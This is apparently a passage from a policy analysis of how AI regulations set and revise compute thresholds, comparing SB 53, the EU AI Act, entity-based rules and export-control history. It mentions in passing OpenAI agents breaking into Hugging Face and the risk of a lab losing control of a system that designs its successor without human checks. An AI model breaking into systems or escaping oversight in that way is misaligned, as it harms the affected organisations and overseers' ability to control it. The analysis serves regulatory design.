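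A test that directly measures a danger loses less of its value when every leading model passes it. If the trigger is the ability to break into a hardened network without help, then once every leading model can do it, every leading model should have the matching safeguards. The regulator can no longer use the test to rank the models, but the reason for the rule remains. A mathematics test is a proxy, like compute, and a fixed score on it goes out of date in much the same way. However, an outdated score covers almost every model, while an outdated compute threshold covers too few of the capable ones.

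Indexes such as ECI can replace outdated tests with new ones, but developers' duties then depend on which tests the index-makers choose and how they link them to the old ones. Each update can change the scores of models already on the market, so a legislature that wrote a threshold of 205 into law would need to specify which edition of the index applies.

### Regulating the company

A company's revenue or research budget doesn't fall when its training methods improve. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law should regulate large AI developers rather than individual models, with spending on AI research as one possible criterion. They think that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and that many of the risks come from how a company behaves in general, including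 how it protects its secrets and what it does with models it never releases.

Events since then support part of the case for triggers based on the developer. A rule for companies with large research budgets would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, however much compute OpenAI had used to train them, though the duty to report would still have depended on how the law defined an incident. Companies could also tell whether the rule applied to them before training a model, because they would already know their budgets.

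A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in revenue from AI products, training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 500 staff working on AI. Companies would also need to have systems that meet a separate test of frontier capability. A new state commission would regulate them, and they would have to notify it before expanding an AI system's capabilities, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026).

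*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general measures of company size. Some leading AI companies have few employees, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The initiative mostly avoids this problem by counting only AI spending and staff. Its revenue measure could still cover a retailer that sells "AI-enabled" products, and the capability requirement would then have to exclude it.

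Small developers with efficient methods are a harder problem. The report's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced an influential model despite its small size. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so a company could afford one while spending $50 million a year on research, a tenth of the initiative's figure. Distillation would let it match a leading developer's earlier models for less money. California's legislature found in SB 53, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

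Whether a rule based on company size covers the right developers depends on the danger. The few companies with the largest budgets are the right ones to watch if the worry is that a leading company will lose control of its strongest internal system, or will use AI to design that system's successor with no human checks. If the worry is that someone will use a model to make a weapon, every developer that reaches that capability matters, not just the first, and the rule exempts most of them.

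A list of the leading companies, such as the top five by research spending, would be harder to manipulate by releasing extra models than a list of the largest models. But a sixth company could have a model almost as strong as the fifth's and face no obligations.

### Who California may cover next

SB 53 uses revenue only to narrow a rule based on compute. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded all foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns.

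California's recommendations of November 2026 take the opposite approach. The state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", and companies would undergo independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. Taken literally, this would cover a two-person start-up adapting somebody else's open model. But in the same announcement, independent oversight is for "powerful" models, which suggests that a bill would have to set a cutoff. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

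The Carnegie report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, says that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Two recent laws could provide part of that system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

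If California required tests of every AI company, it would not need a compute threshold. But testers would spend most of their time on obviously harmless models, and there are too few qualified testers for that.

### A low compute line, then tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as a first filter, if regulators use it at all. In a two-step rule, a fairly low compute threshold determines who must test, and the test results determine any remaining duties. The threshold can be low because crossing it only requires a developer to pay for the tests, and the tests can be thorough because only a few dozen models a year need them.

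Suppose a company with $60 million in revenue trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, matching the model's capability in October 2023 would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the threshold in that month's executive order.

Under SB 53, the company has no duties to the state for this model, because it was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if tests showed that the model could break into power companies' networks, the company would not have to report an incident involving it. Revenue of $2 billion would not change this, because SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that already have a model above the threshold. If the company had such a model, it would have to use the act's reporting channels for that model only (LegiScan's *CA SB53* describes these channels). The act would cover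 the smaller model only if the company used more than 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training, which also counts toward the threshold.

Under a two-step rule with a threshold of 10²⁵, the company knows from its training plan that it must test. Suppose an independent tester then finds that the model has no dangerous skill in biology but can attack hardened networks without help. The company must protect the model's weights against theft, limit who can use its hacking abilities and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. It has no extra duties for biology. If the tester had found neither skill, the company would submit the results and test again after any major further training. If the tester couldn't rule out a skill, the safest rule would be to treat it as present until a second test gave a clear answer.

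| Model | SB 53 | Two-step rule, threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, no dangerous skill found | no duties | test and report the results |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, dangerous hacking skill found | no duties | test, then safeguards for hacking |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no dangerous skill found | incident reports, and more if revenue is above $500 million | test and report the results |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, dangerous hacking skill | no duties | no duties, because nobody has to test it |

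The EU AI Act comes closer to this than SB 53 does, but all its duties apply from the start, and the developer has to argue to be released from them.

That order protects better against bad tests. Suppose 30 new models a year pass the threshold, five of them have a dangerous skill, and testers find it in four. The two-step rule would put full duties on those four models instead of all 30, but none on the fifth dangerous model. A sensible compromise would keep some light duties, such as incident reporting and basic security, for every model above the threshold. An incident report could then reveal the skill that the tests missed.

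The first filter is still a compute threshold, so it wears out too. How long it lasts depends on the margin between the threshold and the least compute with which anyone has reached the dangerous skill:

time until the filter misses a dangerous model = halving time × log₂(margin)

If leading developers first reach a skill with 10²⁶ FLOP and the filter is at 10²⁵, the margin is tenfold. If the least compute needed for that skill halves every eight months, the filter lasts 27 months. It lasts about 14 months if that compute falls as fast as Mertens and colleagues found among major developers, 50-fold in about two years, and about six months at the 8,000-fold rate they found when they included small developers. A hundredfold margin doubles each of these times, but it lowers the filter to 10²⁴ FLOP, where it starts to cover university laboratories and would require testing about 15 more models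 a year.

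## How thresholds are revised and what delay costs

A compute threshold that marks a capability goes out of date within a year or two, so somebody has to keep updating it. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update thresholds and add other measures as the technology develops. The EU lets its executive do this, while in California the legislature must pass a new law each time.

### Who can change the number

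The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which it issues itself under powers that legislators gave it. It describes the threshold as one of the few parts of the AI Act that it can change without the full legislative procedure. According to its *Article 51* page, it "shall adopt delegated acts" when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

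According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting an act to revise a threshold. The European Parliament and the Council (the member governments) then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. A threshold adopted in December 2026 would therefore normally apply from March 2027, or from June with an extension.

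The Commission has been under pressure to use this power since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky. The Commission intended to brief governments on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change by April.

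In July the EU amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications, but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. Enforcement powers took effect on August 2, and three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

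Part of the difficulty may be that the Commission's advisers and the Act's wording suggest different thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a capability. With about 15 new models a year in each tenfold band of compute, that suggests a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the present one. The Act's reference to algorithmic improvements suggests a lower one. The study proposes regular reviews and notes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

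California's SB 53 requires a regular review of its definitions but does not let the reviewing agency change them. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

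If the legislature adopts a January 2027 recommendation in that year's session, the change will ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Legislators need a two-thirds vote to make a bill take effect immediately.

The clause also limits what the department is likely to recommend. The department must favor definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. A count of operations meets each of these criteria better than an index of algorithmic efficiency or a capability test. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If it takes that to mean the largest training runs, it will have a reason to raise the threshold. A higher threshold would exempt some models that the law covers now, in addition to the Claude models already below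 10²⁶.

New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will report every year. The office can use these reports to point out that the threshold is out of date, but the reports alone don't change it. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and the Department of Homeland Security would update those definitions annually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

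### The cost of waiting

Under the erosion formula, an unrevised threshold exceeds the compute needed for its original capability by a factor of 2^(months ÷ halving time).

| Halving time | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.5-fold | 5.3-fold | 147-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 181-fold |
| 14 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 20-fold |

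If 15 new models a year appear in each tenfold band, a 2.8-fold drift means that the rule misses about 7 new models a year that it would have covered if it had kept up. A 23-fold drift means that it misses about 20. With a halving time of five months, the rule misses about 11 new models a year after one year and 33 after three years. With a halving time of fourteen months, it misses about 4 and 12. Most of these models may be harmless, so the count measures lost oversight but is a poor measure of damage.

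Frequent reviews help less than they seem to if each takes a long time to become law:

largest drift = 2^((time between revisions + time from evidence to law) ÷ halving time)

Suppose California revises its threshold every year and each revision takes a year to become law. With an eight-month halving time, the threshold is 2.8 times too high on the day it takes effect and eight times too high just before the next revision takes effect. Under the EU procedure, which allows three months for objections, a threshold revised every year would be 3.7 times too high just before the next revision takes effect, not counting the months the Commission needs to write the act.

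Regulators could reduce the error by setting each threshold at the level they expect to be right halfway through its time in force. If California did this for each year's threshold and forecast the halving time correctly, the error would never exceed about 1.7-fold in either direction.

Chinese planners set carbon intensity targets for five years at a time, which would be far too long for compute thresholds. If China's economy grows one percentage point faster than forecast each year, its output is about 5 percent above forecast at the end of the plan, while five years of algorithmic progress at the middle rate makes a compute threshold 181 times too high. China also sets annual targets within each plan, but these did not keep the 2021–25 plan on course, so frequent targets are of limited use unless somebody acts on them.

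### Export limits on computers

The United States has updated a computing threshold by hand before. It restricted exports of fast computers during the Cold War, and by the 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Training compute, by contrast, is a total number of operations. Early in 1994, the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

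In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, with almost no restrictions on the first and a near-total ban on the last. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell these countries computers above a certain speed, and the limit was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones.

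| Date announced or in force | Limit for military buyers, third tier | Limit for civilian buyers, third tier |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

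The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months on average. But the limits didn't change for three and a half years, while ordinary computers caught up with them, and then the government raised them five times in 30 months. In the fall of 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as fast enough that the government classed it as a weapon.

Congress had meanwhile made revision slower. After American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, a November 1997 law required exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before shipping computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. The president could raise that level, but the increase took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. The increase announced in February 2000 took effect that August, after the White House had already announced the next one. Later that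 year, Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

The measure itself also went out of date. MTOPS rated individual machines, and by the late 1990s buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster that did the work of a restricted one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speed of a computer's processors with a weight for each type:

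adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A computer with non-vector processors could therefore perform 2.5 trillion operations a second before reaching the limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. The government had to raise the new limit several times in the following decade.

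This history gives some support to updating thresholds by hand, because officials did keep changing the number, though in bursts. But it is a poor guide to AI. Each increase relaxed the rule, so when officials were late, the rule became too strict, and computer makers with sales at stake had good reason to complain until officials raised the limits. A compute threshold that tracks a capability has to fall, so delay makes the rule too loose, and the companies that escape it have no reason to object. In the EU, the governments that Bertuzzi names as pushing for a revision wanted a higher threshold.

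A threshold that follows the largest training runs is more like the computer limits. It has to rise as hardware improves, and developers just above it would press for each increase, so manual revision is more likely to work.

### Quarterly caps in California

In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with a much faster revision cycle. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors). It would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Governor Newsom's November recommendations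 had also called for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, Newsroom America reported.

Developers would report monthly on how much compute they use for safety work and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. This would give the office up-to-date data for each adjustment, which the Commission and the Department of Technology lack. Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but does not name them. The cost of the evaluations is still unsettled.

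A cap on a share of compute is a ratio, so it has the same weakness as an intensity target. The bill's actual figure isn't public, but suppose the cap starts at 10 percent and a company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning expect for the world. If the cap didn't change, the company could use 4.1 times as much compute for self-improvement a year later. To keep the amount at its starting level, the office would have to cut the cap by about 30 percent every quarter, to 7, 4.9, 3.5 and then 2.4 percent. To also offset algorithmic efficiency that doubles every eight months, it would have to cut the cap below 1 percent within the year.

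Quarterly adjustment makes cuts like these possible, but they would be hard to defend politically, since each would look like a new restriction even if it only kept the old one in place. A limit on the amount of compute would not need to be cut as the company's total grew, though the office would still have to account for better methods.

### A formula or an official

A formula is attractive mainly because it changes the threshold without a new decision. If a law lowers the threshold every year, a company that wants to keep it the same has to persuade someone to intervene. Under SB 53, the same company only has to stop a bill from passing, which is usually easier. Lobbyists would still try to influence the formula when legislators wrote it, and they could try to change it later, but they would have fewer chances.

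A formula also raises fewer delegation problems. EU legislators may delegate only "non‑essential elements" of a law, as LexisNexis notes, and American courts expect a legislature to give an agency a principle to follow. A fixed schedule leaves an agency little discretion for anyone to challenge. An index raises more delegation problems than a fixed schedule if a private organization chooses the tests it uses.

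If an indexing formula contains a mistake, each adjustment repeats it. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to inflation with a formula that compensated many future retirees for inflation twice, once through their wages and again through the benefit table. The error grew with inflation until Congress corrected it in 1977. People born just after the cutoff then received noticeably less than people slightly older, and they campaigned about it for years. A compute index would have a shorter record behind it than consumer prices did, so a similar mistake is quite possible.

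How wrong can an index be and still do better than leaving the threshold alone? Suppose the index shows efficiency doubling every h₁ months when it really doubles every h₂. After t months,

error of the indexed threshold = 2^|t/h₁ − t/h₂|

error of the frozen threshold = 2^(t/h₂)

The indexed threshold is closer to the correct level than the frozen one whenever the index's halving time, h₁, is more than half the true halving time, h₂. The index can therefore overstate the pace of progress by up to a factor of two and still do better than a frozen threshold. If the index uses a halving time of five months and the true one is eight, then after three years the indexed threshold is too low by a factor of 6.5, while the frozen one is too high by a factor of 23. If the true halving time is fourteen months, the indexed threshold is too low by a factor of 25 and the frozen one is too high by a factor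 of only six. Published estimates of the halving time vary enough that either case is possible.

These comparisons treat errors in both directions as equally bad, but they probably aren't. A threshold that is too high misses models that may be dangerous. One that is too low makes small developers pay for tests they don't need. That cost is modest if the rule is only a first filter, but much larger if every duty applies as soon as a model crosses the threshold. A legislature with the second kind of rule therefore has more reason to let officials set the number, since they can notice when it is wrong.

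Officials can also respond to things that no formula includes, such as a new training method or an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But they have to be willing to act, and the Commission has had clear authority over the EU's threshold since August 2024. A legislature could combine the two approaches by writing a schedule of cuts into law and letting an agency suspend or enlarge a cut if it publishes its reasons.

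Developers would then know the likely threshold years ahead, though the threshold could still change during a large training run. Applying the threshold in force when training starts would solve this for companies, but it would let some start early to get the higher threshold.
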